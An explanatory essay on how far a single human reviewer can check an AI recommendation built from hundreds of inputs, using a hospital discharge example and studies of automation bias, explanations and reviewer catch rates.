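# Can one human reviewer verify an AI recommendation built from many inputs?

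## How much of a many-input recommendation can one person check?

A many-input recommendation is one that a system computes from more inputs than the reviewer has time to inspect. For example, an AI system might read the 400 entries in a hospital patient's record (blood results, nursing notes, drug orders, vital signs) and recommend sending the patient home. One doctor must approve the discharge before it can go ahead, a step called the sign-off. If she needs ten seconds to open an entry, read it and decide whether it looks right, the whole record will take her about 67 minutes. A dozen such discharges would take more than thirteen hours.

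So she checks a sample, and twenty entries take her three minutes and twenty seconds. If one of the 400 entries is faulty, say a potassium result that the laboratory filed under the wrong patient, and she picks her twenty at random, her chance of opening it is 20/400, or 5%. That chance rises only in proportion to the time she spends, so she needs 33 minutes for an even chance and 63 minutes for a 95% chance.

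Some faults are visible only when two or more entries are read together. Suppose one blood result shows that a patient's kidneys are weakening, and a drug order elsewhere in the record raises the dose of a medicine that the kidneys clear. Each is ordinary on a ward, but together they are dangerous, and the doctor can see this only if she opens both. If she reads twenty of the 400 entries at random, her chance of opening both is (20/400) × (19/399), about 0.24%, or one in 420. She would have to read 283 entries to have an even chance, which would take 47 minutes. If a fault is visible only across three entries, twenty random ones will include all three about once in 9,300 tries.

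A reviewer can also open an entry and miss the error in it. A doctor who spots the misfiled potassium result half the time she looks at it has a 2.5% chance of finding it, compared with 5% if she always spots it when she looks.

Random sampling is much better at catching faults that are common within the record. If a bad data import has corrupted ten of the 400 entries, a random sample of twenty has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. With forty corrupted entries, the chance rises to 88%. A spot check is therefore a fair test of general sloppiness but a very poor way to find a single serious mistake.

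### Searching with knowledge

A competent doctor checks the entries where she knows trouble usually shows, such as the latest temperature, the kidney function, the drug list and the night nurse's note, rather than a random sample. If the twenty entries she chooses include the faulty one in 60% of cases, she finds it twelve times as often as she would by choosing twenty at random, in the same three minutes. Her knowledge also makes her more likely to open both entries in a related pair. When she sees weak kidney function, she looks up the drugs that depend on the kidneys, so her chance of opening both entries is close to her chance of opening the first. She can also go to the bedside. A patient who is confused and short of breath should not go home, whatever the 400 entries add up to, and she can see that without checking any of them.

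Some evidence suggests that directed search beats exhaustive reading. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, reports on medical diagnosis experiments that found little relation between how thoroughly doctors collected data and how accurate they were. Medical students who described their own method as thorough collection were significantly less accurate than average. The chapter's explanation is that forming a hypothesis tells a person what to look for next. But the students described their own methods, and weaker students may collect everything because they have no hypothesis. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter, Larrick and Feiler describe expertise as schematic, meaning that experts hold organised patterns instead of a long list of facts. They trace this research to studies of chess masters. An entry that breaks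 a pattern stands out to someone who knows the pattern.

Expertise cannot point a reviewer to a kind of fault she does not expect. A system that combines 400 entries can go wrong because of one that no doctor would think to open, such as a timestamp in the wrong time zone or a weight in pounds where the software assumes kilograms. An experienced reviewer may do worse than the random 5% at finding such faults, because her experience leads her to check other entries. Hospitals and banks also have to decide who counts as an expert, and Larrick and Feiler note that people's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with their later performance.

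Software can direct the search too, by highlighting entries to check, but how well this works depends on how it ranks them. The usual method highlights the inputs that carried the most weight in the AI's calculation. This helps find a wrong entry that drove the recommendation. If the misfiled potassium result made the patient look well, it will be near the top of the list. But the method won't find an entry the AI overlooked, because that entry had little or no weight. A doctor who uses her three minutes to check the twenty highlighted entries will not open the overlooked one, whereas checking twenty at random would have given her a one in twenty chance of opening it.

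People may not notice when highlighting points to the wrong place. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs with the help of a model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction. Others also saw highlighting of the parts of the picture the model relied on, highlighting from a different model trained to pick up on the background, or random blobs, mostly away from the face. The average error was 8.4 years with the prediction alone, 8.0 with the genuine highlighting, 8.5 with the background model's highlighting and 8.7 with the random blobs, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The random blobs did not significantly reduce people's trust in the predictions either, and people rated their reasonableness as an explanation at 4.71 out of 7, against 5.37 for the genuine highlighting.

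Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that highlighting made people worse at a related task. They told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled an image and asked them to pick, from five options, the label it had given. Workers who saw maps of the image areas that influenced the classifier chose correctly 73% of the time, against 81% for those who saw none. In a stricter second experiment, the figures were 63% and 73%. Both studies used untrained people and an older kind of image highlighting, so a radiologist with long practice on one system might do better. But they show that a highlight can look helpful and carry no useful information.

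### How many facts a person can weigh together

Even if the doctor opens exactly the right entries, she still has to work out what they mean in combination, and mental capacity limits her there more than time does. Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues tried to measure that capacity in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave participants bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics and asked them to complete a verbal description to match each graph. In a simple problem, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. In a three-way interaction, that dependence itself varies with a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing. Each variable had only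 two values. The researchers chose interactions because a person has to keep all the variables in mind at once to solve them, rather than working through them in pieces.

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who read such graphs as part of their work. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one participant as saying of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back". This limit of about four variables agrees with separate research on working memory, the store that holds information while a person uses it. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a short review, puts its central capacity at three to five meaningful items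 in young adults.

One person may still be able to review a recommendation with more than four inputs, because the experiment deliberately stopped people from splitting the problem up, as they normally would. Much of a discharge decision can be split up. The doctor can confirm that the fever has gone, then forget about it and ask whether anyone is at home to help. A "meaningful item" can also be large. A kidney specialist may treat a whole set of results as a single item with a name. The graphs also required explicit reasoning about how the parts relate, which is a different process from recognising a familiar pattern by experience. The limit applies where the meaning of one entry depends on three or four others at once and the doctor has no familiar pattern for the case.

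Those are also the cases in which a complex model can add the most. A patient reviewer can follow a simple score line by line, even a long one, because it only adds up points for each entry. A model that outperforms such a score because it has found interactions among many variables is doing what the academics in Halford's study could not do in their heads. Halford warned that a worker with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves some of them out. A doctor who does this before signing off may well believe that she has checked the full recommendation.

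If an old study of betting experts is a guide, no one could tell the difference from her confidence. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, described the study in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. He gave eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who specialize in rating horses' chances, a list of 88 variables from past-performance charts, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each chose the five variables he would most want, then the ten, twenty and forty. According to the CIA chapter, they then forecast the first five finishers in 40 past races, with the names removed. They forecast each race four times, using five, ten, twenty and then forty variables.

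| Items of information per horse | Winners picked correctly | Handicappers' own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% |

The figures come from *Additional information*, an online text on decision-making, which also reports that each race had ten horses, so guessing would have picked 10% of winners. Average accuracy stayed flat, but with more information three of the eight experts became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. In the text of the talk, which Big Al (2020) reposted on a finance blog as *Study of Horse Handicappers*, Slovic reports that the experts also became less consistent with more information, changing their rankings more when they judged the same race a second time.

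The study tested only eight handicappers. Each had put his best five variables first, so the later ones were bound to be less useful, which makes the flat line less surprising. Forecasting a race also differs from checking a record for mistakes, where the fortieth entry may be the one that matters. The CIA chapter cautions that extra information does sometimes improve judgment, and that contradictory information can lower confidence. But it reports the same gap between confidence and accuracy among 32 psychologists who read a case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions after each. It also describes experiments in which statistical models fitted to experts' decisions described those decisions better than the experts' own accounts of how they had weighed the evidence. The experts overestimated how many factors they had used. A doctor who writes "full record considered" may therefore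 be sincere even if the decision rested on only three or four entries.

### Showing the reviewer how the model works

One response is to show the reviewer how the model produced its recommendation from the inputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple pricing model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw the value it gave to each fact or saw the model as a black box. The experimenters varied only how they presented the model, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

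To test whether people would catch a bad recommendation, the experiments included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw the model as a black box, even though the figure should have helped them notice the error. The second experiment found the same effect with 750 people and prices reduced to ordinary American levels. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

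Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, the clear model's disadvantage disappeared. So the researchers ran a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message corrected the price further than those who did not, and among them, whether the model was clear or a black box no longer made a significant difference.

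The clear model with eight features looks like the nearest thing in these experiments to a real many-input system. On the ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, people who saw it were least able to predict the model's output, followed the model least closely and made the largest pricing errors. But this finding came from an unplanned, post hoc analysis. The planned analyses covered the effects of transparency on the odd apartments and of the red message. The researchers saw no strong sign that the number of features affected whether people caught the big mistake, so they used only the two-feature model in the fourth experiment. The evidence that a visible calculation can distract reviewers from an odd case is fairly good. The evidence that more inputs make this worse is only suggestive, and it comes from a model with eight inputs, far fewer than 400.

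The red message also relied on the experimenters knowing in advance which apartments were odd, and no hospital knows this about its patients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but they did not test one. Such a model might well flag a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, but it would miss a patient whose entries all look normal because one of them belongs to somebody else.

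### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation might still help if it tells the reviewer when to doubt the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in most earlier studies, explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI alone was more accurate than either the people alone or the two together. Anything that made people defer to the AI would therefore have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them see when to doubt it. Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to that of an average person and tested 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test.

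The person and AI together beat either one alone on every task, which is a real point in favour of human review. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing people only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, so they tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. In a pilot study on beer reviews, people relied less on wrong answers when the software highlighted words for both the positive and the negative reading. The researchers guessed that the second set of highlights kept people from stopping at a positive opening and missing the complaint at the end.

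Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld suggest a reason for this pattern in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an AI's explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that for a single decision it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning. They illustrate this with two texts in which software has highlighted a passage. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the highlighted sentence in a trusted source gives Ulm, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If the question is whether a film review is positive, a highlighted sentence of praise doesn't settle it, because the verdict may be in the last line.

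At best, checking an AI recommendation is like checking the answer to a certain kind of computer science problem, where finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking a proposed one is quick. For example, a person told only that a maze has a way out must solve it or trust the claim, but a person shown the path can trace it with a finger. Showing the path lowers the verification cost, which is the time and effort needed to establish whether a recommendation is right.

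Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. It did in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the pair did not outperform both. In the remaining three, it did, but it performed just as well without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were published, so this pattern supports their theory less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

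Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) come closer to a direct test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, because they deliberately varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze; when the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. In small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), the drawn path made no reliable difference to how often people agreed with wrong suggestions. It reduced that agreement in large mazes (50 by 50), where solving the maze alone was hard work and following the path took comparatively little effort.

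The later studies varied the effort of checking and the reward for a correct answer. When the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to trace, people did no better than with no explanation. When a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent, they accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI. When the software turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody agreed with a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong advice is partly a choice about how much effort to put into checking, and that designers can change that choice.

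This is the most encouraging evidence in the field for human review, but it comes from mazes in which the researchers gave every wrong path a visible error. In the blue version, the software had in effect already found the error, and the person only had to notice the colour. A discharge recommendation may contain nothing like the wall that exposes a wrong path. Fok and Weld describe two ways ordinary explanations can fail a checker. The AI may give a sensible reason for a wrong answer, which reassures her. Or it may give a poor reason for a right answer, so she either rejects the answer or works the case out from the beginning and saves no time.

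Fok and Weld also suggest a version of the maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A path drawn to the recommended exit shows that it can be reached, but not whether it is nearer than the other two. They expect, but have not tested, that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. A recommendation to discharge a patient today is similar because it implies that going home is better than another night on the ward or a transfer to rehabilitation. A reviewer can't check that comparison from an explanation that lists only the reasons for going home.

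Most of the people in these experiments were online workers with no special knowledge of the task, so doctors and loan officers may use explanations differently. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared 37 studies and found that they contradicted each other on nearly every design question, including whether experts follow AI advice too readily. They report that people with more knowledge of a field depend less on explanations of single cases, because they can often decide from the raw data. That is a good reason to want an expert reviewer, but her expertise helps less as the raw data grow beyond what she can read.

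### Summaries by language models

A language model can now turn a record of 400 entries into a page of prose, but there is still little research on how well people check such summaries. Fok and Weld's table includes two experiments on questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues gave people a fixed written argument for an answer, which did not help. Bowman and colleagues let people question the system interactively, which did. Because the experiments had different designs, they can't show whether the conversation made the difference. Ziadeh and Knoche found that very few studies of conversational assistants compared one design with another, and none had examined whether an assistant should give reasons for the actions it recommends. When such assistants processed data without explaining how, some users trusted the result and others wanted to know the method.

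Linking each statement in a summary to the entry that supports it makes those statements faster to check, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to find what the summary leaves out. If a summary has twenty linked statements, the doctor can follow every link in three minutes and twenty seconds. Each check resembles the question about Einstein's birthplace, and she will see if the potassium value in the summary differs from the one in the laboratory report. But she has opened only twenty of the 400 entries. If the model left out the drug order that made the kidney result dangerous, no link leads to it. To establish that nothing important is missing, she has to read the other 380 entries, which takes another 63 minutes.

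One partial remedy is to let the doctor ask the system specific questions, such as "which current drugs depend on kidney function?", and to give each answer its own links. Her knowledge then guides the search, which is probably the best use of it. She still has to think of the question, and if the system wrongly answers "none", that is much harder to check than if it names the wrong drug.

### A proof of 17 million lines

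A reviewer can sometimes verify something too long to read. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If such a proof ran to 17 million lines, a person reading one line every ten seconds without stopping would need more than five years to finish it, but a computer could still check it.

A small program tests every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the whole proof if one fails, so nobody has to read the 17 million lines. It catches a fault that involves two distant lines as easily as a fault in one. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they meant to prove, which requires reading the statement, the definitions behind it, and the axioms that the proof assumes. A mistake there, such as a definition of prime numbers that includes 1, could yield a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But the amount people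 have to read does not depend on the length of the proof.

A discharge recommendation has no such checker. A computer cannot test the sentence "This patient can safely go home" until somebody defines "safely", perhaps as a chance below 5% of an emergency return within thirty days. Any such definition leaves out things the doctor cares about, such as whether the patient will be able to wash and eat. Unlike a proof's axioms, which everyone can read and agree on, the entries in the patient's record are also reports about the world that may need checking. Software can confirm that it calculated a dose correctly from the recorded weight, but it cannot confirm from the record alone that the nurse weighed the right patient.

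Chance also limits what a reviewer can verify. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and an identical recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. A reviewer could not have predicted the difference from the files. Even the outcome is weak evidence about whether the recommendation was sound, because a good decision can turn out badly. Sometimes there is no outcome to check, since a bank that refuses an applicant does not find out whether she would have repaid.

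A computer can still check parts of these recommendations. It can test all 400 entries for missing values, impossible numbers and mixed-up units, and compare all 79,800 pairs with a list of known dangerous combinations, in less time than the doctor takes to open her first entry. If the list includes that medicine and failing kidneys, she no longer has to rely on her one chance in 420 of catching the problem. A bank's software can recompute an applicant's ratio of debt to income in the same way. But a list of rules doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, or whether going home is right for this particular patient. The doctor has to consider both herself in the time she has.

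## How often do reviewers accept a wrong recommendation?

A doctor can have the decisive entry open in front of her and still approve a wrong recommendation. Her catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects. If an AI system wrongly recommends ten discharges and she stops four, her catch rate is 40%. Researchers have measured catch rates, or something close to them, from about 20% to about 90% among radiologists, physicians, military cadets and students in a flight simulation.

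Most of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, such as one to discharge a patient who should stay. It can also lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem, such as a dangerous potassium result, because the system did not flag it.

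### People with and without an automated aid

A reviewer who misses a fault might have missed it without the AI too. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid, to find out how much the automation contributes. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, evidently describes the same experiment in detail.

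Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. This happened 100 times in all. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It stayed silent on six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Students could check an instruction by glancing at another part of the same screen.

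The aided students missed 41% of the six events that the aid did not announce, while the unaided students missed only 3% of the same events. The rest of the task was identical, so this is good evidence that the aid caused omission errors. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one student rejected all six instructions, and nearly a quarter followed them all. Some of these errors may have been ordinary slips, because the unaided students had no instructions to follow and so provide no rate for comparison.

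Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right. They underestimated its accuracy, thinking on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both types.

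These students had to handle a joystick, which probably made them rely on the aid more than someone reading at a desk would. But trained pilots did no better in a test described by Aviation Today (2000). On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a false message announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. So what reviewers say they would do with a doubtful recommendation may poorly predict what they do when they get one.

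### Does experience protect a reviewer?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying breast images. Beside each image they saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

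| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. It also reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. The true catch rates may be somewhat higher than those in the last column, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose a different wrong category still counts as incorrect. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how worrying the image was.

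The experiment has serious limits as a guide to hospitals today. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the same people would have misjudged without it. The difficulty of those mammograms may explain part of the fall from 80% to 20%, but probably not all of it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make and that no patient's care depended on the readings. These differences could have distorted the result in either direction. Frequent errors give radiologists a reason to be suspicious, so they might catch fewer of the rare errors that a better system makes. But they might also look harder when a real patient is waiting for the result.

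In another mammography experiment that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also spent less time looking at the cancers in these cases. The omission errors seen in the flight task thus also occur among professional breast-screening readers. But the experiment had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

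More recent evidence suggests that training can make a large difference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents in Turkey read 15 written descriptions of breast cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the residents chose what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy. About half the estimates were wrong. Junior residents, those in their first three years, chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. In cancer cases, a wrong estimate cut the junior residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%.

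The senior residents in Atman and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice far better than the radiologists with 15 years' experience in the 2023 experiment, probably because the errors were easier to see. The residents are unlikely to be better doctors. Each wrong estimate differed from the right one by between 33 and 80 percentage points, and the cases described the findings in words, so a resident did not have to find anything in an image. Someone who knew what those words imply could tell at once that the number did not fit. The senior residents' ratings support this explanation, as their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the juniors. The cases were also fictional. ChatGPT wrote them, and two radiologists checked them and set the correct answers.

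Ziadeh and Knoche found a related pattern when they asked why published studies disagree about automation bias. Five of the studies that found the bias used online workers on questions they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts, but on tasks outside their normal work. Of the studies in which experts did a task that matched their real job, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found little or none.

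This is a reason to expect more from a hospital doctor than from the average experimental subject. Doctors have a patient to think of, whereas online workers earn more by hurrying. But a small study can miss a real effect, and Ziadeh and Knoche compared the studies' conclusions without pooling their measurements. The mammography experiments don't fit the pattern well either, since those radiologists were experts at a familiar task. Experience seems to help most when it lets reviewers see the error for themselves.

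### Physicians advised by a language model

A language model can support a wrong answer with a fluent argument, and a physician may have to work through most of the case to find the error. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how well physicians handle such errors. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

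Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Participants given sound advice named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

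These scores allow a rough estimate of how often physicians rejected wrong advice. If the 76.1% covers all six cases, and the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, physicians in that group would have been right in about 90.5% of the sound cases and 62% of the flawed ones. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of these physicians never saw the errors. Among those who did read the wrong advice, the share who rejected it was probably lower than 62%.

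In the trial, wrong recommendations still influenced physicians who had received 20 hours of training. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the way people respond to confident advice from any source.

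The few results from ordinary clinics look more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnosis, test ordering, treatment plans or anything else they examined. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers planted no errors, so the trial reveals little about whether the doctors would have caught one.

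### Reviewers with evidence of their own

The highest catch rates come from an experiment that used a form of cognitive forcing, in which people recorded their own judgment before seeing any advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

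In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 8% of the trials in which it gave one. The comparison group did so in about 18%. Both figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

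Subtracting the adjusted figures from 100% gives catch rates of 92% and 82%, but these overstate how often both groups caught the AI's mistakes. The study counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, even if that answer was the same mistake the AI made. Many first answers were probably wrong, since in the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the comparison group 52%, barely better than chance. If they did as well in the main test, cadets whose first answer was correct switched to the AI's wrong one about 11% of the time, and the comparison group did so about 35% of the time.

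Even so, the cadets held out against wrong advice far more often than most of the people in the other experiments. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training, while the comparison group showed no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the comparison group in other ways, including their skill at recognising aircraft, and they took the test three years later, when AI was much more familiar.

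A study of real decisions gives stronger grounds for optimism, because the errors reviewers faced were accidental and children's safety was at stake. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, with help from software that combines the county's records on the people involved into a risk score. For a time, a glitch gave the software some wrong inputs, so some of the scores it showed were too high or too low.

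De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when the glitch had made it wrong. This held even for high scores, where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

They could do this because they had information besides the score. They had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, which the software did not take into account. They could also look up the family's history in the county's systems. The glitch affected the values the software calculated from those records, but a screener who read the records directly could see that a family with a long history of serious concerns had an oddly low score. The study cannot show which of these clues a particular screener used, or whether she knew the score was wrong. She may simply have given more weight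 to what she had heard and read.

A hospital doctor has the same advantage when she can examine the patient, but she loses it when the error is in the record itself. With the misfiled potassium result, she and the software read the same false value, and looking it up again would show her the same number. The Allegheny study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the software would have produced with the right inputs, so it does not show that screeners would notice a bad score from software that was working as designed.

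### What makes automation bias stronger or weaker

The effort of rejecting a recommendation matters as well as the effort of checking it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed 2,784 people tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and asked them to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted, accepting each one or flagging it as wrong. Some participants, chosen at random, also had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one. They flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones than the other participants did.

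Having to type even one number lowered the catch rate. Hospital software that lets a doctor approve a discharge with one click but requires a written explanation for a refusal might likewise produce more approvals, regardless of the quality of the recommendations. But removing that requirement would often leave no record of why the doctor disagreed.

The same experiment offered a bonus for high accuracy to test whether money would make people more careful, but the bonus had no meaningful effect. A larger bonus did help in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but the tasks and payments differ too much to say why the results conflict. An organisation therefore cannot assume that rewarding accuracy will make reviewers more accurate.

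Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three of the ten figures each person checked were all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference either, although they had expected early impressions to affect later judgments. The result casts some doubt on the idea that the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment led the radiologists to trust the rest, although ten correct answers may persuade people more than three do.

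Participants' existing attitudes to AI made more difference. Beck and colleagues asked them six questions about AI and automation a week before the task, so that the survey would not influence how they did it. The answers predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. Sceptics caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not just rejecting everything. People who favoured automation accepted wrong figures more often.

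This does not mean that making reviewers more sceptical would make them better at reviewing. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and people who distrust AI may also read tables carefully. In the West Point data, individuals' views of AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues allowed for the difference between cadets and the public. The cadets as a group did fit the pattern, since they were less inclined than the public to think AI more accurate than humans.

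Telling people about automation bias seems to help a little. In a second experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students did the flight task after one of three kinds of training. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. Another heard that they must check them. A third also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. Out of six wrong instructions, the three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59, so they caught 36%, 45% and 57%. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no effect, and the training did not reduce omission errors.

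A hospital policy that requires doctors to verify the recommendation resembles the second group's training, which did not reliably work. Explaining how people go wrong worked better. But a reviewer can know about automation bias and still not know which recommendation to doubt, and the students who got this explanation followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tried to supply that information in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, yellow or green light. Each rating averaged the judgments of three other language models.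 Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Given that interval, the improvement may be small or substantial. The physicians saw both the general accuracy figure and the individual ratings, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. If most of the improvement came from the ratings, the additional models were detecting some of the errors for the physicians, and the benefit would shrink wherever those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

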